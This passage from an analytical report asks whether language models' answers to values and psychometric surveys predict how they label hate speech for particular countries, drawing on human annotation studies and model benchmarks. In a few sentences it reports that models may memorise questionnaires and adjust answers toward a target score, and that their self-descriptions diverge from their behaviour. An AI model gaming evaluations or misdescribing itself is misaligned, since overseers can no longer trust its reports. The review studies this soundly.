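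Disagreement between regions was highest for comments that mentioned a social group, such as Muslims or transgender people. The forum most needs guidance on these posts, but regions don't always divide on them as their survey values would suggest. One comment asked whether growing American support for abortion and same-sex marriage changes God's law. Most annotators in the Arab countries and North America found it offensive, while most in Sub-Saharan Africa and Western Europe did not. The two religious regions, the Arab countries and Sub-Saharan Africa, therefore disagreed, even though the comment touches on three questions from the Inglehart-Welzel map. This is only one comment, chosen because regions disagreed about it, and each region's majority may rest on only a few people.

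### Five English-speaking countries

A larger dataset of human labels by country would help test whether people in culturally similar countries label alike. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* introduced CREHate, which contains 1,580 posts labelled by people in Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa and the United States. Each country's label for a post is the majority vote of five annotators.

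The labels from all five countries matched on 56.2% of the posts. For pairs of countries, the labels matched on an average of 78.8% of posts, from 74.0% for Singapore and South Africa to 83.7% for Australia and Britain. Pairs that were further apart on an index of cultural distance based on Hofstede's dimensions tended to have matching labels less often (correlation −0.658, p = 0.039).

This is the most direct evidence here that a culture survey predicts labelling, but the p-value is too low. It was calculated as if the ten pairs of countries were independent observations, when they come from only five countries and each country appears in four pairs. Suppose Singapore were culturally distant from the other four countries, which were equally close to one another, and its labels differed from theirs by a constant amount. The correlation across the ten pairs would be −1. But even if culture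 had nothing to do with labelling, there would be a one-in-five chance that the country with the odd labels was also the culturally distant one.

Singapore's labels tended to differ most from the others. However, the annotators came from different crowdsourcing platforms: Tictag in Singapore, Prolific in Australia, Britain and South Africa, and Amazon Mechanical Turk in the United States. Some of the differences between countries could therefore be differences between platforms.

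The researchers also formed random groups of five annotators, ignoring nationality, and compared their majority labels. These groups agreed on about 81% of posts, only two points more than the average pair of countries. So most of the disagreement between countries is roughly what we would expect between any two small groups of people. Agreement between Singapore and South Africa was seven points lower than between the random groups, which is a clearer sign of a real national difference.

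Two of the researchers then read 400 of the posts on which countries disagreed and judged the likely reasons. Sarcasm was the most common reason, followed by annotators' personal bias on divisive topics. A values survey might help predict that bias, but it can hardly show whether someone will notice sarcasm.

### The ecological fallacy

Even if countries' average survey values reliably predicted how their people label on average, one person's survey values might not predict how that person labels. Assuming that a relation between countries also holds between people is the ecological fallacy, which *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) discusses for labelling. In this invented example, two people in each of three countries rate the importance of God from 1 to 10 and label the same 100 posts.

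| Country | Less religious person | More religious person | Country average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | God 2, flags 30 posts | God 4, flags 20 posts | God 3, flags 25 posts |
| B | God 5, flags 40 posts | God 7, flags 30 posts | God 6, flags 35 posts |
| C | God 8, flags 50 posts | God 10, flags 40 posts | God 9, flags 45 posts |

People in more religious countries flag more posts on average, and the country averages correlate perfectly. But within every country, the more religious of the two people flags fewer posts. This could happen if religious countries had stricter customs about insults, which their less religious citizens also followed. If the two people in each country had flagged the same number of posts, religiosity and flagging would be unrelated within countries.

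An alignment score built on country averages has the same weakness. Suppose the forum were in country C and had to choose between model X, which answers 9 on the importance of God, and model Y, which answers 6. Based on the country averages, it would expect X to flag 45 posts and Y to flag 35, so it would choose X. But a model that answers like the people of country C may not have learned C's customs about insults. If the models instead followed the pattern within countries, X might flag 30 posts and Y 45, and Y would match C's flagging rate exactly despite its worse survey score.

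A weak relation between individuals' survey values and how they label doesn't show that country averages are unrelated to labelling, because customs or laws can affect labelling across a whole country. Language models are neither individuals nor countries, so a relation found among either may not hold among models.

### How much values explain in individual ratings

Orlikowski and colleagues tested whether group membership helps predict individual labels. They trained a small language model on toxicity labels from 5,002 American annotators, then added information about each person's gender, age, education or sexual orientation. This did not significantly improve predictions, and assigning people to random groups worked just as well. However, the model had already learned from each annotator's other labels, which may have made group information redundant.

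Knowing annotators' demographic groups is also a poor substitute for knowing their values. *That is Unacceptable* (2025), a study of how people judge "cancelling", found no significant relation between annotators' demographic traits and their moral foundations. More recent studies have therefore measured values directly.

In *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), 100 Americans rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to a chatbot from 0 to 100. They also completed questionnaires on their values, moral foundations, empathy and familiarity with AI, and the researchers condensed the answers into three factors. Together with ten demographic traits, these factors explained 2.3% of the variance in ratings. Allowing traits to interact, so that education, for example, could change the effect of a value, raised this to 6.9%. The content of the requests explained 27.3%.

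The share due to values alone must be smaller than 2.3%, and the strongest predictors were experience of online toxicity and frequent use of social media. The significance tests also overstate the evidence, because the model allowed for differences between requests but not between annotators. It therefore treated 150 ratings from one person almost as if they came from 150 people.

However, traits predict a person's general severity better than their share of the variance in single ratings suggests. If stable differences between people made up 39.5% of the variance, as in the 21-country study, then 2.3% of the total would be about 6% of those differences. That corresponds to a correlation of about 0.24, or about 0.42 with interactions. These figures are rough because the two studies used different tasks.

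Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, did allow for differences between annotators as well as between texts. They reanalysed four datasets of harmful language with a method that shrinks weak or uncertain effects towards zero, and kept only the effects whose 90% credible intervals excluded zero. In two of the datasets, no annotator trait had an effect on its own, although some traits mattered in combination with other traits or with certain kinds of text.

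The annotators from 21 countries were randomly divided into two halves, and each half was analysed separately. Care was the only trait that had an effect by itself in both halves. About half of all the effects appeared in both. A difference in how Egyptians responded to abusive words appeared only in the first half, so a company that studied only the Egyptians in that half could have mistaken a quirk of its sample for a national trait.

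In the fourth dataset, the traits that consistently had effects by themselves were whether annotators were fine with seeing a particular comment and whether they thought it should be removed. The answers to these questions are almost labels themselves. Questions about the material seem to predict labels much better than questions about life in general.

People's values may predict their labels better when the task is to label values. In *Whose Values?* (2025), people marked which of 19 values they saw expressed in social media posts. For eight of these values, how strongly a person held the value predicted whether they saw it in a post. Agreement between annotators was low (average rank correlation 0.201).

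### A benchmark for models

These studies suggest that a few broad traits correlate at roughly 0.1 to 0.25 with how severely a person labels in general, and perhaps more strongly when traits interact. None of the studies of individuals used the World Values Survey, so its questions could predict labelling better or worse than these traits do.

If the true correlation among models were 0.2 instead of 0.6, and survey reliability were still 0.5, the model with the higher survey score would be the better labeller in only about 55% of random pairs. With the reliabilities assumed earlier, a study would need nearly 500 models to have an 80% chance of detecting that correlation, so a null result from 16 models would not be evidence that models differ from people.

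The comparison with human studies isn't exact, because those studies relate people's values to how severely they rate. For models, the question is whether those with survey answers close to a country's also produce labels close to that country's. An equivalent human study would test whether Egyptians whose survey answers are typical of Egypt also label posts as Egyptians typically do. Researchers could run this test for moral values with the 21-country data, which contain both moral scores and labels.

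In the *PluriHarms* data, GPT-4.1 also predicted people's ratings better from their other ratings than from a description of their values. Li and colleagues gave the model each participant's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. Its average error was 0.196 on a scale from 0 to 1. With only a written summary of the person's values, which a language model had inferred from the same 100 ratings, the error was 0.233, and with no information about the person it was 0.263. The summary therefore provided less than half of the improvement that the ratings did, even though it was based on those ratings and not on a general survey. This is a reason for the forum to pay for a modest set of Egyptian labels before paying for a better survey.

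## Comparisons of models' questionnaire scores with their other behaviour

People's values predict their labels only weakly, but a model's questionnaire answers might still predict its behaviour on other tasks. Several research groups have tested this by giving the same models a questionnaire and a separate task, such as writing reference letters or giving advice. None of the tasks is annotation, and most of the studies don't vary the country. But they do test the forum's assumption that a model's answers to direct questions reveal tendencies that carry over to other work.

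### Tests of sexism, racism and morality

*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung, Lutz and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on three questionnaires that psychologists had validated on people. The models ranged from the small Gemma 3 1B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer ones have since replaced them. It paired each questionnaire with a task in which the same attitude might show.

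| Questionnaire | Task | Behaviour score |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent Sexism Inventory (22 statements, such as "Women are too easily offended") | Write 48 reference letters, half for Kelly and half for Joseph, with matching ages and occupations | How far the letters use stereotypically male words for Joseph and female words for Kelly |
| Symbolic Racism 2000 Scale (8 questions about Black people) | Recommend five neighbourhoods from a list of 20 to a user who is white or Black | How much better off the neighbourhoods recommended to white users are |
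| Moral Foundations Questionnaire (30 items on care, fairness, loyalty to one's group, authority and purity) | Give advice on 227 everyday dilemmas | How often the advice favours the moral concern at stake |

They first checked the questionnaires' reliability by reversing the order of the answer options, with each option keeping its number, and counting how many answers stayed the same. Qwen 2.5 7B kept 19% of its answers on the sexism test and Llama 3.1 8B kept 28% on the racism test. Random answers would match about 17% of the time with six options and 25% with four, so these two models did little better than chance. Gemma 3 1B kept none of its answers on the racism test, which would happen if it always chose the option in the same position. Larger models did better, and Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 86% on the sexism test and 70% on the racism test.

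The models' scores on different tests correlated in the way psychologists would expect from people. Models with higher sexism scores also had higher racism scores (0.47). Models that placed more value on authority agreed more with "benevolent" sexism, which portrays women as pure and in need of protection (0.43). Models that placed more value on fairness agreed less with hostile sexism (−0.37). With only 17 models, none of these correlations is clearly different from zero.

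Jung and colleagues found that the test scores of 16 models did not predict how the models behaved in the tasks. They left out Centaur, a model trained on psychology experiments, because it didn't follow the task instructions well enough. For sexism and racism, the correlations were negative, so models that gave less prejudiced answers on the tests tended to show more prejudice in their letters and recommendations. For the five moral concerns, the correlations were negative or weakly positive.

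Unreliable answers can't fully explain this result, because noise weakens a correlation but does not by itself reverse it.

### Why the tests agree with each other but not with behaviour

Two tests can correlate because they share a format. Suppose both scores depend partly on how strongly a model avoids offensive answers, and this tendency correlates at 0.7 with each score. If the tests had nothing else in common, their scores would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, close to the observed 0.47. If the tendency did not affect which neighbourhoods a model recommends, neither test would predict the recommendations.

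The same tendency could account for the other two correlations. A model that tends to give inoffensive, modern-sounding answers would endorse fairness, reject hostile statements about women, and show less support for authority and chivalry. Agreement between questionnaires is therefore weak evidence that either measures an attitude that influences what the model does.

The published task scores fit this account. Across the 16 models, the rank correlation between sexism in the letters and racism in the housing recommendations is only about 0.10. The two tests seem to have something in common that the two tasks lack, although 16 models are too few to establish the difference.

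### Problems with the tasks

Model size may be a simpler explanation for the negative correlation for racism. To recommend richer neighbourhoods to white users, a model must be able to identify which neighbourhoods are rich. The gap between the recommendations for white and Black users was almost zero for Gemma 3 1B (0.01), which may have little information about San Antonio's neighbourhoods. Within the Qwen 2.5 family, the gap rose steadily from 0.86 for the smallest model to 3.21 for the largest. Jung and colleagues note that larger models also tended to give less racist answers on the test. If size improves a model's ability to identify both rich neighbourhoods and acceptable answers, the two scores will correlate negatively across a panel of mixed sizes. Among models of similar size, the scores might be unrelated or positively related.

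The letter task's word lists are flawed because the published list of stereotypically female "communal" words includes "her" and "him" but not "his". The researchers counted words in five categories and averaged the five ratios, so a score of 1 means no stereotyping. Two 400-word letters might be identical except for names and pronouns, with eight other communal words in each. If Kelly's letter says "her" twelve times and Joseph's says "his" ten times and "him" twice, Kelly's has 20 communal words and Joseph's has 10, giving a ratio of about 2.05 for that category. Even if the other four ratios are exactly 1, the letters score 1.21. The models scored between 1.42 and 1.75, so differences in how often they use pronouns could affect their order.

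The moral dilemmas match the questionnaire only loosely. The questionnaire's purity items concern chastity, disgusting acts and God's approval, while one of the purity dilemmas is about whether to confront a friend who refuses to shower. Advising the confrontation counts as valuing purity, but a model might advise it because it favours frankness. The models also differed little on this task, which leaves a questionnaire little variation to predict. On fairness, for example, all 16 favoured the moral concern in 59% to 71% of dilemmas.

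Jung and colleagues acknowledge that they used only one task for each construct. Their results are good evidence against assuming that such tests work, but a different measure of sexism could give a different correlation.

### Values in responses to real questions

In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) tried to match the task to the questionnaire more closely. They tested eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families on ten basic values, such as power and hedonism, and on the Big Five personality traits.

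The measure of behaviour used 104 real questions from chatbot users and people seeking advice, each with five prepared responses. In earlier work, 681 people had rated how similar each response was to their own thinking and had also filled in questionnaires. A response counted as expressing power if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least 0.30 with how much the raters valued power.

The researchers then calculated the probability that each model would generate each response. They scored each value by averaging the log-probabilities of the responses that express it, first within each question and then across questions. Ranking the ten scores gives the model's value profile, which they compared with its profile from a questionnaire.

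Two questionnaires about values gave similar rankings, with an average correlation of 0.74, but they correlated at only 0.31 and 0.28 with the profile from response probabilities. The two personality questionnaires correlated at 0.77 with each other and at 0.26 and 0.11 with response probabilities. These results varied widely between models. On the longer values questionnaire, the correlation with response probabilities was 0.72 for the largest Qwen 2.5 model and −0.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model.

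This method penalises long responses because it adds up the log-probabilities of a response's tokens (words or word fragments). A 50-token response averaging −1 per token totals −50, while a 70-token response averaging −0.9 totals −63 and ranks lower, even though its tokens are more probable on average. If the responses expressing hedonism were long, hedonism would rank low for every model, and it did rank lower than in the longer questionnaire for all eight. Song and colleagues repeated the analysis using the average log-probability per token. Some correlations changed, but the gap between the two kinds of agreement remained statistically significant.

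They also tested whether people's questionnaire profiles predict which responses they identify with, using participants who had been left out when linking responses to values. The relation held, so the responses and the questionnaires have something in common. But the participants rated how similar the responses were to their own thinking, which is another form of self-report, so we can't tell from this test how well the questionnaires would predict what people actually write.

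### A questionnaire written for language models

Questionnaires written for humans may fail because they cover the wrong topics. Contreras (2026) tested this in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* with 300 new items about habits known to differ between language models, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. Twenty-five models from 17 developers, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, each answered every item 30 times.

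Factor analysis, which groups items that vary together, reduced the answers to five dimensions. The models' scores on these dimensions were reliable, with correlations of at least 0.965 between repeated runs. Contreras then collected 2,500 replies to 20 ordinary user requests. A panel of 151 people rated 300 of the replies on the same five dimensions, and three language-model judges also rated the replies. The table gives the correlations across the 25 models.

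| Dimension (meaning of a high score) | Self-report and human ratings | Self-report and model judges | Human ratings and model judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness (adapts and engages) | 0.18 | 0.53 | 0.59 |
| Deference (stays in scope, withholds judgement) | −0.10 | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness (is cautious, refuses ambiguous requests) | −0.14 | −0.11 | 0.63 |
| Boldness (is original and opinionated) | 0.10 | −0.11 | 0.55 |
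| Verbosity (adds disclaimers, preambles and offers) | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.51 |

Only self-reported verbosity showed much relation to human ratings. Its correlation with them was 0.71 after correction for noise in both measures, but the 95% confidence interval before correction runs from −0.18 to 0.70. Self-reported verbosity also failed to predict how many words the models wrote (a correlation of 0.12). The average correlation between self-reports and human ratings was 0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.18. At 0.09, people would give the higher rating to the model with the higher self-report in only about 53% of random pairs.

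The models' self-reports most clearly failed to match human ratings on guardedness. The human ratings were more reliable on this dimension than on any other, which suggests that people could see real differences in how cautious the models were. For example, Claude Opus 4.6's self-reported guardedness was two standard deviations below average, but people rated its replies as slightly more guarded than average.

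Twenty requests may give few chances to observe a model's typical behaviour, and the 300 rated replies amount to only about 12 per model. Contreras estimates that noise in the human ratings limited the observable correlations to a maximum of 0.55 to 0.78, depending on the dimension. Most of the correlations in the first column are well below these limits.

For responsiveness, self-report agreed much better with the model judges than with people. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only in a single test without correction for multiple comparisons. This matters when checking questionnaire scores against another model's opinion instead of people's. If the forum used a strong model's labels in place of Egyptians' labels, the survey scores could appear to predict labelling because both models learned similar habits in training.

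### Stated values and chosen actions in different countries

These three comparisons describe models in general, while a cultural alignment score is about a particular country. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) is closer to a country-level comparison because its tests, called ValueActionLens, cover twelve cultures and eleven social topics. A model states how far it agrees with a value in a given setting, then chooses between an action that expresses the value and one that goes against it. The choices often did not match the stated values, and the size of the mismatch varied considerably between settings and models.

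If survey scores match a model's other behaviour better for some countries than for others, evidence that they predict behaviour for the United States would be no reason to trust the score for Egypt.

But ValueActionLens compares a model's stated values with its own actions. A model answering for Egypt could rate obedience as very important and choose the obedient action every time. It would be consistent even if real Egyptians care less about obedience and would often choose differently. Another model might report Egyptians' values accurately and then choose actions that reflect its own defaults. The forum needs a model whose choices match Egyptians', and consistency between values and actions helps only if the stated values are also accurate.

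### People are inconsistent too

Language models and people both show a gap between their answers and their actions. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared questionnaire answers with choices in everyday scenarios and reported average correlations of 0.32 for models and 0.41 for people.

The correlations for models and people differ by only 0.09, which weakens the claim that models are unusually inconsistent. Each correlation is calculated across ten values, so its standard error is about 0.38. Even an average over ten independent models would have a standard error of 0.12, which is larger than the difference. The result also shows why the other studies need a human comparison on the same tasks. Jung and colleagues contrast their models with people, whose scores on such tests do relate to behaviour, but they cite earlier human studies for this and did not have people write the letters or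 recommend the neighbourhoods.

However, the human figure doesn't make questionnaires more useful for choosing a model, because the correlation of 0.32 is across values within one model, and choosing between models depends on the correlation across models. Suppose model A rates kindness 5 and power 2 on a questionnaire, then chooses kindness over power in 80% of scenarios. Model B rates them 6 and 1, and chooses kindness in 70%. Each model's choices match its own ranking, but B rates kindness higher than A does and chooses it less often, so a company that used the questionnaire to find the kinder model would pick the wrong one.

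Widely shared preferences can also raise such correlations. If nearly everyone ranks kindness above power in both the questionnaire and the scenarios, one person's answers will correlate with a stranger's choices. Researchers could calculate that correlation as a baseline. If it were 0.35, the average of 0.41 would mean that people's own answers predict their choices only slightly better than a stranger's answers do.

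The forum can ask Egyptians and each model to label posts directly, so it doesn't need to infer their labels from a questionnaire. It therefore doesn't matter to the forum whether a questionnaire would predict people's labels as badly as it predicts models' labels.

### Competing explanations of the gap

Jung and colleagues suggest that direct questions on sensitive subjects trigger safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. A model would then reject a sexist statement but still describe Joseph as a leader and Kelly as warm in the letter. Their experiment can't confirm this, because every model in the behavioural comparison had been trained to follow instructions. It would help to compare models before and after that training. If the explanation is right, the questionnaire answers should change much more than the letters.

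Song and colleagues provide better evidence that models react to recognisable questions. Established questionnaires contain obvious cues to the value or trait each item measures. When the researchers rewrote the items to hide these cues, the models answered items on the same value or trait less consistently, which suggests that some of the consistency came from recognising the topic. But the less consistent answers may not be closer to the models' behaviour elsewhere, and rewriting an item may also change its meaning.

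The models may have memorised the questionnaires. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (Han et al., 2026) reports strong signs of memorisation in 21 models, which could also adjust their answers to reach a target score. The affected questionnaires include the longer values questionnaire that Song's group used. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the results from the 25 models, though, because Contreras wrote the items for that study.

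Those new items also weaken the explanation that human questionnaires measure the wrong things in models, because the gap remained even though the questionnaire and the raters used the same five dimensions. That explanation fits the moral dilemma results in Jung's study much better, since the items and the task had little in common.

The answer format probably contributes as well, since both Jung and Contreras compared ratings on a scale with free text. Contreras also wrote items that described a scenario with four possible responses. The models' ranking on these items was unrelated to their ranking on direct statements about the same habits (average correlation −0.07). Both kinds of item had fixed responses, so results can differ even without free text. ValueActionLens also found a gap when models chose between two listed actions. A model's survey answers could therefore be inconsistent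 with its hate-speech labels even though both tasks require it to pick an option.

No single explanation fits all the results. Contreras suggests that developers train models to describe themselves as careful but rarely as brief or wordy, which would explain the pattern for guardedness and verbosity. But this compares only two dimensions, and the correlation for one of them might be zero.

### How much of this applies to cultural scores

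Jung's group and Contreras measured how models describe their own attitudes and habits. A survey without cultural prompting is similar, because it collects the model's default opinions. The two studies' results are therefore a reason to doubt that a model's default answer about God predicts how it labels posts about religion. This is an argument by analogy, because neither study measured how far a model's answers were from those of a country's respondents.

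With cultural prompting, the survey partly tests what a model has learned about a country. A model that answers accurately as an Egyptian has learned something about Egypt, and might use it when labelling posts for Egyptians. The failures of self-report are less relevant here, because a model could have learned a lot about a country and still describe its own behaviour inaccurately.

When Song and colleagues told models to take the role of someone from a particular demographic group, the models' questionnaire answers differed between groups in much the same way as real people's do. The probabilities the models gave to the prepared responses did not shift in this way. If the same holds for countries, mentioning Egypt in the prompt would improve the survey score without changing how the model behaves.

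Some evidence counts against extending the result that far. In Jeripity Venkata's study of free-text advice, naming the user's country changed the advice considerably. That prompt described the user instead of giving the model a role, and the model wrote its own text. A test with prepared responses might also miss a change that would appear in free text, for instance if a role made all five responses less probable by a similar amount.

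The forum could test this on its own task before collecting any Egyptian labels. It would run each candidate model on a few hundred posts with and without a mention of Egypt in the prompt, then compare the number of labels that change with the number that change when it runs the same prompt twice. If the first number is barely higher, a survey score that improves when the prompt mentions Egypt gives no reason to expect better labels.

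## Comparisons of survey values with hate-speech and offensiveness labels

The studies of letters, recommendations and advice did not test labelling, which is the forum's task. A few other studies have tested models on hate speech, either alongside a political questionnaire or by comparing the models' labels with those of people in several countries.

### Models trained on partisan text

Feng, Park and colleagues (2023), in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, changed a model's political leaning and then checked its labels. They took four copies of RoBERTa, a small early language model that fills in missing words, and trained each further on left- or right-leaning text from news sites or Reddit, after removing text that a classifier flagged as hateful. To place each copy on the Political Compass, they had it fill in the missing verb in "I ___ with this statement"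 for each of the test's statements.

The left-leaning Reddit text moved RoBERTa's score from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social axis, which runs from −10 (most libertarian) to 10 (most authoritarian). Most of the other shifts were fairly small. The researchers then trained every copy on the same labelled hate speech and, separately, on the same examples of misinformation. The table gives some of the resulting scores out of 100, with a column for each kind of partisan text.

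| Task | Left-leaning news | Left-leaning Reddit | Right-leaning news | Right-leaning Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All hate speech | 88.75 | 88.78 | 88.45 | 88.34 |
| Hate speech against Black people | 89.93 | 89.84 | 88.81 | 88.03 |
| Hate speech against LGBTQ+ people | 90.19 | 89.96 | 88.91 | 88.43 |
| Hate speech against Christians | 87.82 | 87.65 | 89.62 | 87.65 |
| Hate speech against men | 85.63 | 86.20 | 86.93 | 83.69 |
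| Hate speech against white people | 86.22 | 85.13 | 86.35 | 86.86 |
| All misinformation | 88.61 | 87.84 | 86.51 | 86.01 |

The best and worst copies were only 0.44 points apart on hate speech as a whole, but the gaps were larger for particular targets. On average, the left-leaning copies scored 1.5 points higher than the right-leaning ones on hate speech against Black people, and 0.9 points lower on hate speech against Christians and white people. Feng and colleagues say that right-leaning copies tended to do better on hate speech against men, but one of those copies had the best score and the other had the worst. On misinformation, the left-leaning copies were stricter with right-leaning outlets and more lenient with sources such as CNN and the New York Times, while the right-leaning copies did the opposite.

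The compass position may not have caused any of these results. Left-leaning forums probably contain more complaints about racism, and a model trained on them could learn both to reject authoritarian statements and to recognise phrases that demean Black people. The training text would then change both measurements without either one affecting the other. Also, although the left-leaning Reddit copy moved far on the compass, the left-leaning news copy scored slightly higher at detecting hate speech against Black, Asian, Latino, Muslim, Jewish and LGBTQ+ targets, by less than a point in each case.

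The forum only needs the score to predict the labels, so a common cause behind both would be good enough. But the four copies had the same starting point and the same labelled examples, and differed only in the partisan text. The forum's candidates differ in size, safety training and much else, and any of these could affect a model's labels without affecting its survey answers.

### Political personas and hate-speech labels

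*Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) used personas instead of further training on eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Each model took the Political Compass Test without a persona and in five political roles, and the researchers varied the language, wording and answer format 300 times for each. The personas changed the larger models' scores substantially. On the economic axis, Gemma 3 12B scored −2.73 without a persona, 6.94 as a supporter of laissez-faire and −7.42 as a Marxist.

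The same models then labelled 13,320 English posts as hate or not hate against a named group, with and without the personas. Half of the posts were hateful, and they were divided equally among ten target groups. The researchers recorded the probability each model gave to "hate" and estimated how much each part of the prompt changed it. The political role and the wording of its description each contributed a standard deviation of at most 0.13 to that probability. The wording of the instructions contributed 0.06 to 0.10 in every model except the smallest.

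Moving a model across much of the compass therefore changed its labels about as much as rewording the task did. Debevc and colleagues call the effect modest, which is fair compared with the shifts on the compass, but it could still matter in practice. A change of one standard deviation could raise a model's average hate probability from 0.50 to 0.63, which would push many borderline posts over the threshold for removal.

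These estimates also average over all the target groups. A persona that raised the probability for posts about Muslims by 0.1 and lowered it by the same amount for posts about white people would appear to have no effect. Feng's group found differences of this kind. Debevc and colleagues leave the correlation between compass positions and performance on each group to a later revision.

A rough calculation from their tables gives a rank correlation of about 0.90 between survey answers and hate-speech labeling performance across the eight models without personas. The survey measure is the share of social questions that a model answered in the libertarian direction, which rose from 0.50 (chance) in Gemma 3 1B to 0.70 in Gemma 3 27B. The labeling measure is the AUC, the probability that a model rates a random hateful post as more hateful than a random harmless one. Averaged over the ten groups,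 it ranged from 0.52 to 0.69.

Model size could explain the link between a libertarian leaning and good labels, because the number of parameters correlates with the average AUC at about 0.93. Larger models answer the questionnaire more consistently and also recognise more hate speech. The more libertarian models did relatively better on hate speech against minorities than on hate speech against Christians, men and white people (a rank correlation of about 0.7), but size predicts that pattern about equally well.

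Models with similar leanings can also flag very different shares of posts. Gemma 3 27B flagged 69% of the hateful posts about Muslims, while Qwen3 14B flagged 38%. Both lean left and libertarian, and their AUCs for these posts are almost the same (0.64 and 0.63), so they differ mainly in how readily they apply the label "hate". Their compass positions would not have predicted this difference. Position bias may account for part of it, because the researchers did not vary the order of the two labels.

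In a second task, the models classified the sentiment towards the subject of a debate topic as positive or negative. Right-wing and left-wing personas moved the models in opposite directions on the compass but lowered accuracy by similar amounts (11.1 and 9.9 percentage points). A centrist persona lowered it by only 2.6 points. Playing any strong political role seems to have interfered with the task, although the test had only 30 topics and the averages could hide opposite errors on different topics.

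### The pull towards US labels

Unlike these two studies, *Multi3Hate* compared models with annotators from particular countries. Annotators from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China labelled 300 memes with translated captions. The study tested five models that can read images, all since superseded, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The researchers averaged each model's results over six prompts, which varied the order of the labels.

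The researchers tested 50 combinations of model, caption language and prompt, using five languages and running each model with and without the caption typed into the prompt. The model's labels matched the US labels most often in 42 of the 50 combinations. They matched the Indian labels least often in 30 and the Chinese labels least often in 19. With English memes and no typed caption, GPT-4o matched 75.8% of the US labels, 72.2% of the German, 69.2% of the Mexican, 68.7% of the Chinese and 63.1% of the Indian ones. American and Indian majority labels agree on only 67% of the memes, so a model that reproduced the US labels perfectly would match 67% of the Indian ones.

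Part of this US lean may come from how often the models use the "hate" label, because the Americans used it least. A program that never used it would match 49% of the US labels but only 37% of the Chinese ones. A model that rarely flags anything will therefore seem aligned with the US, even if it has learned nothing about American norms. Researchers could check this by adjusting each model's threshold so that it flags as many memes as a given country's annotators do.

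The pattern is less consistent for text. *Exploring Cross-Cultural Differences in English Hate Speech Annotations* tested five models, also long out of date, on the English posts in CREHate. The table gives the percentage of each country's labels that the models matched, averaged over ten prompts.

| Model | Australia | Britain | Singapore | South Africa | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
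| GPT-4 | 78.0 | 79.7 | 74.7 | 78.0 | 80.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 72.4 | 72.5 | 71.9 | 69.3 | 70.6 |
| Orca 2 | 69.8 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 68.8 | 69.1 |
| Flan-T5 | 68.3 | 68.6 | 68.2 | 68.4 | 67.5 |
| OPT | 64.7 | 66.3 | 64.1 | 66.9 | 69.3 |

Only GPT-4 and OPT agreed most with the US labels, and Flan-T5 agreed with them least. On posts where all five annotators from a country agreed, GPT-4 matched 95.3% of the US labels and 87.1% of the Singaporean ones, so noisier labels in Singapore do not seem to fully explain its lower score there.

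The origin of the posts also mattered. GPT-4 matched 80.6% of the South African labels on posts from an older, mostly North American collection, but only 73.8% on posts collected for Australia, Britain, Singapore and South Africa. Understanding some of those posts requires local knowledge, such as that the EFF is a South African political party. A model could give typical South African answers to a values survey without that knowledge.

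### How much depends on the country

A survey score for a country can improve the choice of model only if different models suit different countries. In CREHate, GPT-4 agreed with each country's labels more than any other model did, even in Singapore, where its agreement was lowest. All five models rank in the same order for four of the countries, and in the fifth, the United States, OPT moves from last place to third. Similarly, in Multi3Hate, the five models rank in the same order for German and Chinese labels on English memes without typed captions.

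Overall differences between the models account for about 90% of the variation in the table's 25 scores, and overall differences between the countries account for about 3%. The remaining 7% reflects how well a particular model fits a particular country, and noise. A general test of hate-speech detection would capture the 90%, so a country's survey score would have to predict part of the 7% to add information.

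This split depends on the panel, which ranges from OPT to the much stronger GPT-4. The forum's candidates probably differ less in ability, so the fit with Egypt would account for a larger share of the variation among them. Its effect would still be small in absolute terms, and measuring it would take many labelled posts.

### Naming the country or changing the language

The forum could also mention Egypt in the prompt to try to improve a model's fit. When CREHate asked GPT-4 whether a post was hateful in a named country, GPT-4 changed 6.5% to 8% of its labels, but its agreement with that country did not improve. Agreement fell from 74.7% to 73.3% for Singapore and from 78.0% to 77.4% for South Africa, and stayed the same for Britain. The new labels were therefore wrong at least as often as the ones they replaced.

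In *Multi3Hate*, naming the country associated with a meme's language lowered GPT-4o's agreement with that country's labels in all five cases, by 1.2 to 2.8 points, but none of the drops was statistically significant. Writing the prompt in the country's main language changed GPT-4o's agreement little, raising it by 0.3 points for Germany and 0.7 for China and lowering it by 0.2 for Mexico.

For another model, Qwen2-VL, switching to Hindi prompts for Hindi memes raised agreement with Indian labels by 5.1 points, which was also not significant. Agreement rose more with German labels (6.1 points) and Chinese labels (6.5 points). If the gain is real, the model got better at labelling these memes in general rather than moving closer to Indian judgements specifically.

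In the study by Tao and colleagues, cultural prompting moved GPT-4o closer to the named country's position on the values map for 71% of countries. In *Multi3Hate*, naming the country did not bring the same model's labels closer to local ones. This suggests a prompt can improve agreement on surveys without improving agreement on labels, but the two prompts were not equivalent. In the survey, the model was told to answer as someone from the country, while the labelling prompt only added the country's name. A fair comparison would use the same role instruction, model and countries for both tasks.

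### Personas can change labels without making them more human

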